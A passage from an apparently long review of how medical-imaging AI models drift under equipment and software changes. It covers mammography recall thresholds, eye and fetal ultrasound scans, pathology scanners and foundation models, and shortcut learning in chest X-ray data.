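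The update also explains only part of the original 47.7%. Based on the first reader's results, 45,660 examinations took place before the update and 10,256 after it. Even if Mia had flagged every woman examined after the update, it must also have flagged at least 16,415 (36%) of those examined before the update. The preset threshold was therefore already unsuitable for the old software, and the update made the mismatch worse.

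The human readers did not get worse after the update. The update included several enhancements that may have altered the images, but the study does not identify which one affected Mia or test why the readers coped better. They probably did so because they look for features such as lumps and distorted tissue, compare the images with earlier ones, and can get used to a slightly different brightness or sharpness. Such a change could shift Mia's score, which the software then compared with a fixed threshold.

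A hospital therefore also could not have relied on its readers to notice the problem. All five machines met the NHS quality standards for mammography equipment, so meeting those standards did not guarantee a stable model either.

### A threshold for each software version

Kheiron next calculated a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The calibration data contained few cancers from after the update, so the researchers supplied 35 more from the machine updated first. They also had to count women screened after the update as cancer-free without the three-year follow-up they had previously required.

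The new thresholds were tested on the 45,444 of the 55,916 examinations that had not been used for calibration. Screening had found 303 cancers among them.

| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, two new thresholds | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Cancers flagged | 298 | 277 | 261 |

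The new thresholds would have spared 16,033 women a recall, but Mia would have missed 21 cancers that it flagged with the old threshold. Its recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's. The UK standard of a recall rate below 9% applies to the joint decision of two readers after arbitration, not to a single reader.

The high recall rate is partly due to the calibration rule, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight even though more than 99% of the women do not have cancer. A specificity of 87.6% therefore leads to a recall rate of more than 12%, whatever the sensitivity. A hospital could lower the rate by choosing a higher threshold, but Mia would then miss more cancers.

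Mia also flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers (cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next examination) in the test data. Flagging women at random at Mia's overall rate of 13.0% would have identified about 18 of them, so the result is clearly better than chance. But 15 of the 47 were in women whose earlier mammograms showed no visible lesion even when specialists looked again, and it is unclear whether recalling these women would have led to a diagnosis.

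The threshold for the updated software is less certain than the overall results suggest. On the machine updated first, the test data contained only 31 cancers, partly because the researchers had moved 35 into the calibration data. Mia flagged 26 of the 31, a sensitivity of 84% (95% confidence interval 66% to 95%). Recall still varied between the five machines, from 11.9% to 15.5%, although they were all the same model. Differences between the women may explain some of this variation.

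The Aberdeen study suggests letting hospitals adjust the threshold themselves, but warns that many would lack the data or expertise. To collect 100 cancers for the calibration, a centre would need about 12,000 examinations at the Aberdeen rate of 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, and the machine might receive another update in the meantime.

### Three times as many recalls with the same AUC

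Because the AUC reflects only the ranking, an update can triple the recall rate without changing it. Suppose new machine software doubles the odds of every score s, where the odds are s/(1 − s). The new score is then

s' = 2s / (1 + s).

This formula raises every score between 0 and 1 but never changes the order of two scores. A hypothetical group of 1,000 women, ten of them with cancer, might have the following results:

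| Women without cancer | Women with cancer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 199 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 78 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Before the update, the model recalls the 100 women in the last two rows at a threshold of 0.30. After the update, the scores of the 200 women in the second row also exceed the threshold, so the recall rate rises from 10% to 30%. One of these 200 women has cancer, so sensitivity rises from 90% to 100%, but specificity falls from 91% to 71%.

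The AUC, with ties counted as half, is 0.97 both before and after the update.

Calculating one AUC from a mixture of old and new scores would not reveal the problem in this example either. If half of each group had their examination before the update and half after it, the AUC would still be 0.97. The published Aberdeen AUC of 0.95 also combines both software versions, so it does not show whether Mia ranked women equally well under each.

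In the example, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.46 (2 × 0.30/1.30) restores the original recall decisions exactly. The Aberdeen thresholds fit a similar shift, since doubling the odds would turn 0.2712 into 0.427, close to the 0.4319 that Kheiron calculated. This may be a coincidence, because the two thresholds came from different women.

A new threshold can restore the old decisions only if the change preserves the order of the scores. If an update made one kind of harmless tissue look like a tumour, some healthy women would move above women with cancer in the scores, and no threshold could restore the original order. The same limit applies to methods that realign the scores without using diagnoses, such as the one Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) propose in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*.

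### Google's system on newer machines in London

A second product, from Google, also recalled more women on the Selenia Dimensions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on past examinations of 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. It performed similarly on machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE. Among Hologic machines, however, it would have recalled 10.9% of 4,692 women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of 77,840 examined on the older Lorad Selenia.

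The two confidence intervals are far apart, so chance probably does not explain the difference. But the researchers compared different women, so age, health or local practice could explain some or all of it. The Aberdeen study makes it more plausible that the machine had an effect, because Mia had also gone from older equipment to the Selenia Dimensions there and flagged too many women.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system in the background at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. It received 9,266 new examinations but did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had used historical data to set a threshold for each service. They planned to check the recall rate after about two weeks, because it takes years to learn about all the cancers a system has missed. They wanted the recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's,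 and the predicted number of cases needing arbitration to stay below 2.5 times the usual level.

Both services were well above the target, so the researchers raised the thresholds:

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

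The first service then met the recall target exactly, with a gap of 2.0 points. The second still had a gap of 5.3 points, so one adjustment based on two weeks of data was not enough.

The AUC again did not reveal the problem. When the researchers defined cancer the same way for both datasets, the per-breast AUC was 0.98 in the historical data and in the live test. The live figure is less precise because only 73 women in that test had a cancer found by screening.

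In their discussion, Kelly and colleagues state more firmly than their data support that changes in machine type doubled the recall rate. The historical images dated from 2016, and the live test began seven years later, in 2023 (the discussion gives the gap as eight years). Newer machines had come into use in that time, but the readers had also become more specific, particularly at the second service, which widens the difference between the AI and the first reader even if the AI's scores stay the same. The mix of patients also differed, and more women had cancer in the weeks after the adjustment than before it. Recall rates varied a great deal from week to week.

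Google's summary, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), describes the shift as one between historical training data and modern clinical data, but the paper refers to the data used to set the threshold. This discrepancy leaves the remedy uncertain, because unsuitable training data may require retraining the model, whereas an outdated threshold may only need adjusting. The stable AUC suggests that the threshold was the main problem, but does not rule out smaller weaknesses on particular kinds of image.

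### Three machines in one Swiss programme

In Aberdeen and London, the equipment change was associated with too many recalls. But in a Swiss study, the model's scores were too low on one machine, and it missed cancers.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme in the canton of St. Gallen. The images were taken at six sites in 2022 and 2023, on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. The researchers ran them all through ProFound AI 3.1, a commercial product from iCAD that scores each examination from 0 to 100. Screening had found 115 of the 130 known cancers, and the other 15 were interval cancers diagnosed within a year.

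The product was licensed for all three machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the roughly 6 million images used to train it came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has not published a detailed breakdown, so the number of Philips images is unknown.

Blum and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), first for all the machines together and then for each machine separately. The common threshold was 23.

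| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged, common threshold | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity, common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

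With the common threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machine, but only 2 of 62 on the Siemens machine and 2 of 20 on the GE machine. A manager who looked only at the share of women flagged could have wrongly concluded that the AI worked best on the Philips machine. It flagged 5.0% of women there, which was closest to the readers' actual recall rate of 3.1% and least likely to cause complaints about extra work.

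Differences between patients do not appear to explain the low scores. The researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous breast surgery and whether the woman was attending for the first time, but the average score on the Philips machine was still 6.4, compared with 16.6 for Siemens and 15.8 for GE.

Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged across the programme from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised sensitivity from 83.8% to 85.4%. On the Philips machine, the AI now flagged 25 of the 33 cancers found by screening instead of 21. It still missed eight, so a uniform drop in scores, which a new threshold could correct, does not fully explain the problem. The human readers' sensitivity on the same machine was 94.3%. This comparison favours the readers, since most of the cancers are known only because they recalled the women. But they had the same advantage on the other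 two machines, where the AI came much closer to their sensitivity.

Blum and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on Philips images, but they did not test this. They also mention differences in image quality and in whether the AI receives raw images or images processed for display. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI product on a particular machine if a separate threshold does not help enough.

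The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same women, which usually makes a threshold look better than it will be on new women. They had too few cancers to split the data. The Philips machine accounted for only 35 of them, including interval cancers. The confidence intervals for sensitivity on that machine before and after the change overlap widely (48–81% and 60–90%).

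The simulation also let the AI decide alone, whereas iCAD sells the product as an aid for human readers. In normal use, a reader might still find a cancer with a low score. But readers often assess images from several machines in one session, and the same score can mean different things on different machines. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine, but was well below the Siemens machine's threshold of 37. A reader who does not know this may dismiss a suspicious area too quickly.

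### Better results from the same products

Two of these products have also produced good results in large studies. In the historical part of the Google study, sensitivity was 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first reader, and specificity was 94.3% and 95.2%, respectively. Both sensitivity figures are low because they include interval cancers and cancers found only at the next screening round. The researchers had set the threshold for each service with earlier images from that service, so the equipment probably differed less than it did seven years later.

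A companion study, which Xi and Golden summarise, tested Google's system as the second of two readers, with human panels deciding the disputed cases. Overall sensitivity and specificity were not meaningfully worse than with two human readers, and the number of human readings would fall by an estimated 46%. However, the panels wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. Human review can therefore reject many false alarms caused by a badly set threshold, but it can also reject correct alarms.

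The most informative comparison is GEMINI, a later evaluation of Mia at the same Scottish service (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). It used a newer version of Mia during routine screening between February and October 2023. Two human readers assessed every woman's images as usual, without seeing Mia's results. If they decided against recalling a woman whom Mia had flagged for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed her images.

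Mia assessed the images of 10,889 women. The panel reviewed 1,345 of these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the additional review increased the number detected by 10.4%.

The researchers also simulated replacing the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both decided against a recall. Combined with the additional review, this would have reduced human readings by up to 31% and left the recall rate almost unchanged. The saving would be 19% if three people instead of one reviewed each additional case. The simulation assumes that the first reader would work in the same way without a second person checking the result.

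The researchers used the earlier findings to design GEMINI. They set the thresholds with the older Aberdeen data and postponed all changes to the mammography machines and their software until the study was over. GEMINI therefore shows that Mia can help when the equipment stays the same. It does not test what happens during an update, so it does not contradict the earlier findings.

The match was still imperfect because the machines now ran software version 1.10. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but the researchers could not do so because of limits on time and approvals. At the threshold used for the additional review, Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference could be normal variation or a result of the newer machine software. The version of Mia had also changed, so the comparison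 cannot show whether the machine software was responsible.

GEMINI used Mia in a way that made extra false alarms less harmful. The panel reviewed most cases in under 30 seconds and dismissed 96% of the additional ones, more than half of those because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. A future update that raised the scores would at first just give the panel more work, but if an update lowered them, as may have happened with the Philips images in Switzerland, the panel would see fewer cases and would not know which ones were missing.

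The GEMINI results also apply only to women whose images Mia could assess. Mia excluded about 10% of the examinations it received. Another 4,992 women's images never reached it because an old software fault ended the radiographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Human readers assessed these images as usual, and the cancer detection and recall rates were similar to those of the other women, so the loss probably did not distort the comparison.

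The UK has not yet adopted AI for routine breast screening. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, a trial planned to start in autumn 2025 will test several AI products on a total of 660,000 women across the country. The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* calls it the EDITH trial. Unlike the Aberdeen studies, it will involve many sites, so it may show how well the products work on a wider range of equipment.

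## Eye scans, fetal ultrasound and tissue slides from an unfamiliar scanner

Most of the mammography studies compared different women on different machines, so it was hard to tell how much of a change came from the equipment and how much from the patients. Researchers in other fields have separated these effects more cleanly. One group retrained only the part of its system that reads the scan. Others examined the same patient twice on one day or put the same glass slide through several scanners.

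### Eye scans: a tissue map before the diagnosis

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads these scans and recommends how soon a patient should see a specialist. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the AI company DeepMind developed the system together.

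The system runs two neural networks in sequence. The first, a segmentation network, labels each point of the scan as a kind of tissue or a sign of disease, such as a layer of the retina or a pocket of fluid. Scans are noisy and often ambiguous, so it produces several possible tissue maps. The second, a classification network, receives only these maps and calculates probabilities for the diagnosis and for four levels of referral. The *EBioMedicine* editorial *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment* lists these levels as urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation.

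The model f therefore consists of two functions,

f(x) = c(m(x)),

where m turns the scan x into maps and c turns the maps into a recommendation. A new scanner changes x. But if m still produces correct maps, c receives the same kind of input as before.

De Fauw and colleagues tested this with a second make of scanner. On scans from Topcon machines, the make used in training, the system recommended the wrong level of referral for 5.5% of patients. On scans from Heidelberg machines, it was wrong for 54 of 116 patients (46.6%). The researchers then retrained the segmentation network on Heidelberg scans with tissues marked by hand, and left the classification network unchanged. After that, the system was wrong for 4 of the 116 patients (3.4%).

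The mismatch had therefore almost entirely affected segmentation, the step that turns pixels into a tissue map. The segmentation network learned from hand-drawn maps, not referral decisions, so retraining could not have taught it to compensate for a fault in the classification network, which turns the map into a referral. Once the maps were right, the old classification network worked again.

The fall from 46.6% to 3.4% is better evidence than the earlier rise from 5.5%, because the rise compares Topcon and Heidelberg scans from different patients. The system also did not necessarily become better on Heidelberg scans than on Topcon scans, since with 116 patients a single wrong recommendation changes the error rate by almost a percentage point.

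A new decision threshold, the remedy Kheiron used in Aberdeen, would have been a poor substitute here, because it can move the boundary between two levels of referral but cannot correct a map in which the network has labelled fluid as healthy tissue. The two-part design does take extra work, since someone has to mark tissues on scans from each new make of machine. The maps can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the scanner. *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms*, which tested segmentation networks on two OCT devices, reports accurate results overall but notes that drusen, deposits that form under the retina, make one of the layers hard to trace.

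### Measuring a fetal head with a handheld probe

Doctors use the circumference of a fetus's head to estimate the age of a pregnancy. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) tested whether a model trained on hospital ultrasound images could measure head circumference on images from a handheld probe that costs about $1,350. Such probes could make scans available in places that cannot afford a hospital machine.

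The model marks the pixels that belong to the head. Ordinary software then fits an ellipse to the outline and converts its circumference to millimetres. The training images came from HC18, a public collection recorded on two GE machines at a Dutch hospital. The researchers trained five copies of the model from different random starting weights. The average error was 2.34 mm on 200 hospital images kept out of training.

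For the handheld test, a sonographer at a clinic in the US state of Georgia scanned each woman with both the probe and a hospital machine on the same day, so fetal growth or a change of operator could not explain differences between the two measurements. The hospital measurement served as the reference, and the final analysis included 18 women.

The two kinds of image have different shapes. The model expects a picture 768 pixels wide and 512 high, whereas the handheld images are 987 wide and 1,424 high. Gao and colleagues tried three ways of fitting one into the other:

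| Images and preparation | Average error |
|---|---|
| Hospital images | 2.34 mm |
| Handheld, plain resizing | 49.45 mm |
| Handheld, proportions kept and the empty space filled with black | 16.59 mm |
| Handheld, proportions kept, then a second pass on a close-up of the head | 16.12 mm |

Plain resizing reduces the width to 78% and the height to 36%, so a round head becomes an oval less than half as high as it is wide. (These figures work out to a squeeze factor of 2.2, though the paper reports about 2.3.) The software stretches the model's outline back to the original proportions before fitting the ellipse, so a correct outline would still have given a correct circumference. The error must therefore arise when the model incorrectly outlines the squashed head, a shape that was not in its training data.

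A test on hospital images could not have revealed this fault, because the prepared HC18 images already have the same proportions as the model's input, so plain resizing does not distort them. On the handheld images, the model underestimated the size of every head, by about 16% on average. The results would have looked like head measurements from younger fetuses.

### How much of the error comes from the distortion?

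Gao and colleagues write that the distortion accounts for about a third of the gap between hospital and handheld images. Their figures support this only when compared as ratios. In millimetres, the distortion accounts for most of the gap.

| | Whole gap | Due to distortion | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| In millimetres | 47.11 | 33.33 (71%) | 13.78 (29%) |
| As a ratio | 21.1 times | 3.07 times (37%) | 6.89 times (63%) |

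The first row subtracts the errors: 49.45 − 2.34 gives the whole gap, and 49.45 − 16.12 the part that better preparation removes. The second row divides them. Because the two ratios multiply to give the whole, their shares have to come from logarithms:

ln 3.07 / ln 21.1 = 1.12 / 3.05 = 0.37.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The ratio shows that even after the best preparation, the model is still 6.9 times less accurate than on hospital images, so removing the distortion does not remove the whole difficulty. The millimetres show how much error a clinic could remove without retraining the model or buying a different probe. Doctors use this measurement in millimetres, so 71% is the more useful figure.

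The paper also attributes roughly a third of the loss to the reference measurement, but this third and the earlier one appear to be shares of different totals. The average error fell from 16.12 to 10.48 mm when the researchers compared the model with a person's tracing of the same handheld image instead of with the hospital record. That 5.64 mm drop is 35% of 16.12 mm but only 12% of the whole gap of 47.11 mm.

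### A reference from another machine

Even the 6.9-fold figure is difficult to interpret because the hospital measurement is itself imperfect. On HC18, an expert had measured the same image that the model received. In the handheld test, the reference measurement came from a different image taken on a different machine. The error measured against tracings of the handheld images is 4.5 times the error on hospital images.

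For ten of the women, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld image. These measurements differed from the hospital record by 14.38 mm on average, compared with 12.69 mm for the model, so the whole difference from the record should not be attributed to the model.

The difference in head size probably inflates the ratio too. HC18 covers pregnancies from about 13 to 40 weeks, while the women in the handheld test were in their third trimester. The same percentage error is more millimetres on a larger head.

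The tracings are not an ideal reference either. One person without expert training made them all and could see the hospital measurement, which may have biased the tracings towards it. The researchers also excluded 10 of 28 cases because the tracing and the record differed by more than 10%. They had good reason to suspect mismatched records, since these ten were clearly separate from the remaining cases. But excluding them also makes the people in the study look more consistent with the hospital than they would in a clinic with the same record-keeping.

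Gao and colleagues then tried to adapt the model by training it further on handheld images, using the simpler preparation without the close-up. Training on two images raised the error against the tracings from 9.49 to 11.79 mm. Results improved with more images, but even a model trained on 27 did not significantly improve on the unmodified one. The study was too small to detect an improvement of less than about 3 mm.

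In all ten women with a sonographer's measurement on the handheld image, the model's figure was smaller, by 8.12 mm on average. A simpler correction, adding a constant calculated for each woman from the other nine, reduced the average disagreement to 3.49 mm. The same kind of correction increased the disagreement with the hospital records from 15.74 to 17.43 mm, because the differences between the model's figures and those records had no consistent direction.

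The constant may have little to do with the probe. The skull appears as a band several pixels wide, and the model placed the skull's edge further inside that band than the sonographer did. If the people who labelled HC18 also drew the edge there, part of the disagreement comes from labelling practice and would also occur on a hospital machine.

In *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a broader review, Kumar and Blaivas (2026) report that models trained on one manufacturer's hospital machines frequently lose several percentage points of AUC on handheld devices or another manufacturer's machines. Gao and colleagues' result is a reason to check how the images were prepared before blaming the device for such a loss.

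### One slide, several scanners

Tissue slides allow a stricter test because a slide, unlike a patient, can go through any number of scanners without the tissue being harmed or changed. Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, usually stained with two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue or purple and the surrounding tissue pink. A scanner photographs the slide so that people and software can examine it on a screen.

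Scanning the same tissue on two scanners reveals differences that a comparison of averages can hide. Suppose two pieces of tissue have red values of 140 and 180 on one scanner, and 130 and 170 on another. Comparing each piece with itself shows that the second scanner gives a red value 10 lower each time, even though the two ranges largely overlap and make the scanners look similar.

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real slides. They scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out 480 matching regions, which gave 2,400 images. When they plotted all the images together, those from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners could have seemed to have no major differences. But images from most of the scanners formed separate groups when each image was plotted relative to its counterpart from one reference scanner.

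They then trained a model to outline cancer and the tissue around it, using other slides from two of the five scanners. To measure how far its answers depended on the scanner, they compared the outlines for the same tissue with the Dice score,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is multiplied by 100 here, so identical outlines score 100 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. The average over the ten pairs of scanners was 84.9, and the worst pair scored 75.6. Each machine scanned each slide only once, so it is unclear how well two scans from the same machine would have agreed.

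Agreement across scanners doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake on every scanner. Ryu and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained the model to give similar answers for an image and an artificially recoloured copy. Combining recolouring with a moderate penalty for disagreement raised average agreement to about 90 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary test images. A heavier penalty reduced accuracy, because the easiest way to be consistent is to give the same trivial answer for every image.

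### A fall in F1 from 0.71 to 0.39

In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models graded nuclear atypia, which is how abnormal the cell nuclei look. They used a public set of breast cancer images in which every piece of tissue had been scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu scanner. They trained several models on the Aperio images and tested them on both versions.

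For each grade, they calculated F1 as

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity),

where precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. The best of the models that used full-colour images, VGG19, had the following scores:

| Atypia | Test images | F1, Aperio | F1, Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 60 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Severe | 22 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

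The tissue and the labels were the same in both tests, so the scanner change caused the fall. But the original score of 0.71 was not very impressive, because half of the 120 test images show moderate atypia. A program that always answered "moderate" would have a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67 for that grade.

According to the counts in the paper's statistical tests, the model graded 41 of the 120 Hamamatsu images correctly, including 24 of the 60 with moderate atypia. Always answering "moderate" would have been right for 60 images. A weak model may be especially sensitive to a change of scanner, so this drop in accuracy is not a good estimate of the drop to expect from a well-performing product.

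The loss from changing scanners also depended on the model. For moderate atypia, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.53 for ResNet50, but from 0.71 to 0.11 for Swin-B, a newer design. The same pair of scanners caused F1 losses of 0.16, 0.32 and 0.60 in three models trained on the same images.

Colour was part of the cause. When Srisermphoak and colleagues converted the images to greyscale, one combination of conversion method and model scored 0.45 for severe atypia on the Hamamatsu images, compared with 0.14 for VGG19 in colour. But for moderate atypia, the same combination fell from 0.71 to 0.39. Sharpness, contrast or compression may also have mattered, but the researchers did not test them separately. They deliberately trained without artificial colour changes, which developers often use to prepare a model for unfamiliar scanners.

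Unpaired studies can find losses just as large, but their causes are less certain. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained models to find dividing cells in images from 200 breast tumours and four scanners. The average F1 was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when all the training images came from one different scanner. Ryu and colleagues point out that this collection has no paired images, so differences between the tumours may have contributed to the drop.

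Comparing a model's scores across scanners can mislead. In *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, Huo, Ong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to grade prostate cancer on images from an Akoya scanner, then rescanned 38 specimens on five other machines. Its average F1 was 0.80 on Akoya images and 0.73 on images from the other scanners. The latter rose to 0.88 after the researchers varied the colours in training and converted the images to a common appearance. Removing the scanner's effect would at most restore the score to 0.80 on equally difficult specimens, so the higher score suggests that the 38 specimens were easier to grade than the full Akoya test set, or that the correction also helped in other ways. The drop from 0.80 to 0.73 may therefore understate the scanner's original effect.

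*UWarp* (2025) compared five scans of each of 50 breast cancer samples, using a model that predicts whether a tumour will disappear after chemotherapy. The model's scores agreed better for some pairs of scanners than for others, and its scores on 3DHistech scans correlated less with those from the other scanners.

### Foundation models for pathology

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large model trained on a wide range of tissue images but not for a particular diagnosis. It converts each small piece of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a much smaller model to predict a diagnosis or tumour property from these numbers. A foundation model might learn to ignore the scanner because it is trained on so many images.

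Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested this with slides from 384 breast cancer patients at a Stockholm hospital. They scanned every slide on five machines and compared 14 models, 13 made for pathology and one for ordinary photographs. They trained small prediction models on a separate American collection, then used them to predict each tumour's grade and three standard laboratory markers from the Stockholm slides.

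None of the 14 models was reliably robust. Most of the embeddings contained pronounced traces of the scanner, which changed both the overall arrangement of the slides and which slides were most similar to each other. The AUC stayed largely the same, but the calibration of the predicted probabilities changed. Calibration is how well these probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of 100 tumours to which it gives a 70% probability of having a property do have it.

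This resembles the problem in Aberdeen, but here the slides were identical, so different patients cannot be the reason.

Two of the five machines were the same Hamamatsu model, and their images could not be told apart by eye. Another machine could magnify only half as much as the rest, so some of the differences between scanners may come from magnification, which a hospital could check in advance.

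Models that were larger, newer or trained on more images were not consistently more robust. Models trained on images together with text descriptions seemed more robust, perhaps because their training data were the most diverse, but they were not among the best at prediction. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a large model, or one with a high benchmark score, will be robust to a new scanner.

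Other groups reached similar conclusions using different material. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found scanner bias in several foundation models and reduced it in a system that predicts a gene mutation in lung cancer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 foundation models across 34 medical centres, which also found that models remained sensitive to differences with no biological meaning. Centres differ in staining as well as scanners, so this comparison does not isolate the scanner's effect.

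It is less clear where in these systems to correct for scanner differences. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) left the foundation models unchanged and changed the training of the small models that use their embeddings. With 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients, this reduced the influence of technical differences and made predictions more accurate. The embeddings still contain traces of the scanner, so every new prediction model has to be trained the same way.

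*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined the embeddings of tissue from 46 organs, prepared with 13 variants of the stain and scanned on seven scanners. Changing the scanner seemed to shift all the embeddings by roughly the same amount in the same direction. The study concludes that a proper correction requires changes deep inside the foundation model, although subtracting one constant per scanner would be enough if this shift were the whole effect.

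One of its tests gives a model an image of a piece of tissue from one scanner and requires it to find the same piece among images from the other scanners. Neighbouring pieces of a slide look almost identical, so a scanner-sensitive model can easily pick a neighbour whose colours match instead of the right piece in different colours.

### A multiple-sclerosis tool that coped with unfamiliar scanners

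An unfamiliar scanner does not always cause a measurable loss in performance. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) trained models on breast MRI scans from one manufacturer and tested them on another's. The average AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.764 for models trained on GE scans but rose slightly, from 0.791 to 0.796, for models trained on Siemens scans. Results varied widely between repeated runs, so both changes are rough estimates.

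The clearest counterexample is a model that uses MRI scans to outline the patches of brain damage (lesions) caused by multiple sclerosis. Hindsholm, Andersen and colleagues (2023) built the model and describe it in *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*. They used routine scans of 746 patients at a Copenhagen hospital, from seven scanner models made by Siemens, GE and Philips. The scans differed in magnetic field strength and in how the machines recorded them, and some were blurred by movement.

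To test performance on an unfamiliar scanner, the researchers trained seven more models, each without the images from one of the scanners. They compared each model with the full one on patients from the missing scanner. None of the seven differed significantly from the full model in how well its outlines matched an expert's or in how many lesions it found.

The test included only about 15 patients per scanner, enough to detect a collapse like the one on the Heidelberg eye scans, but it could miss a modest loss. Four of the seven scanners came from Siemens and two from GE, so a model trained without one of them had still learned from the same manufacturer's other machines. Only the Philips scanner tested a model on an unfamiliar manufacturer. All the patients came from one hospital, and the same team had labelled the images.

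Preparing the images may also have helped. Before the model received each scan, the software adjusted its brightness and converted it to a common spacing between measurement points, which removes some of the difference between scanners.

Hindsholm and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the variety of their training data. On the same test patients, they also ran HD-MS-Lesions, an existing tool of a similar design trained on 334 patients from three scanners with one standard set of scan settings. It found 40% of the lesions, compared with 70% for the Copenhagen model, although more of its findings were correct (96% versus 90%). The comparison supports their explanation, but the Copenhagen model also had the advantage of learning from the hospital's own labels.

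But in another experiment, when the researchers cut the training data to a tenth, or about 57 patients, a model trained on a single scanner did slightly better than one trained on all seven. Scanner variety was not enough with so few patients. Adding patients also helped, and most of that improvement came with the increase from 57 to about 115.

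## Chest X-ray collections and fake-image detectors: file source mistaken for the answer

All seven scanners in the Copenhagen study had examined people with multiple sclerosis. Training on a mixture of scanners is less helpful if one scanner supplies most of the sick people and another most of the healthy ones, because a model can then score well by learning which scanner took the picture. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with what the label means.

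### How a wrong rule passes the test

Suppose a team collects 1,000 chest X-rays from patients with a disease and 1,000 from patients without it. Hospital A supplied 900 of the positive images but only 100 of the negative ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. The hospitals use different machines, so their images look slightly different. A rule that considers only the hospital, calling every image from A positive and every image from B negative, is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 images.

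Developers usually set aside a random part of the collection for testing. This part has roughly the same proportions, so the rule scores about 90% there too. The team then gives the model to a clinic that examines 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The clinic owns both kinds of machine and assigns people to them at random.

| | Original collection | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 50 of 100 |
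| Non-cases flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 450 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

At a clinic with only A's kind of machine, the rule would flag everyone. With only B's kind, it would flag no one.

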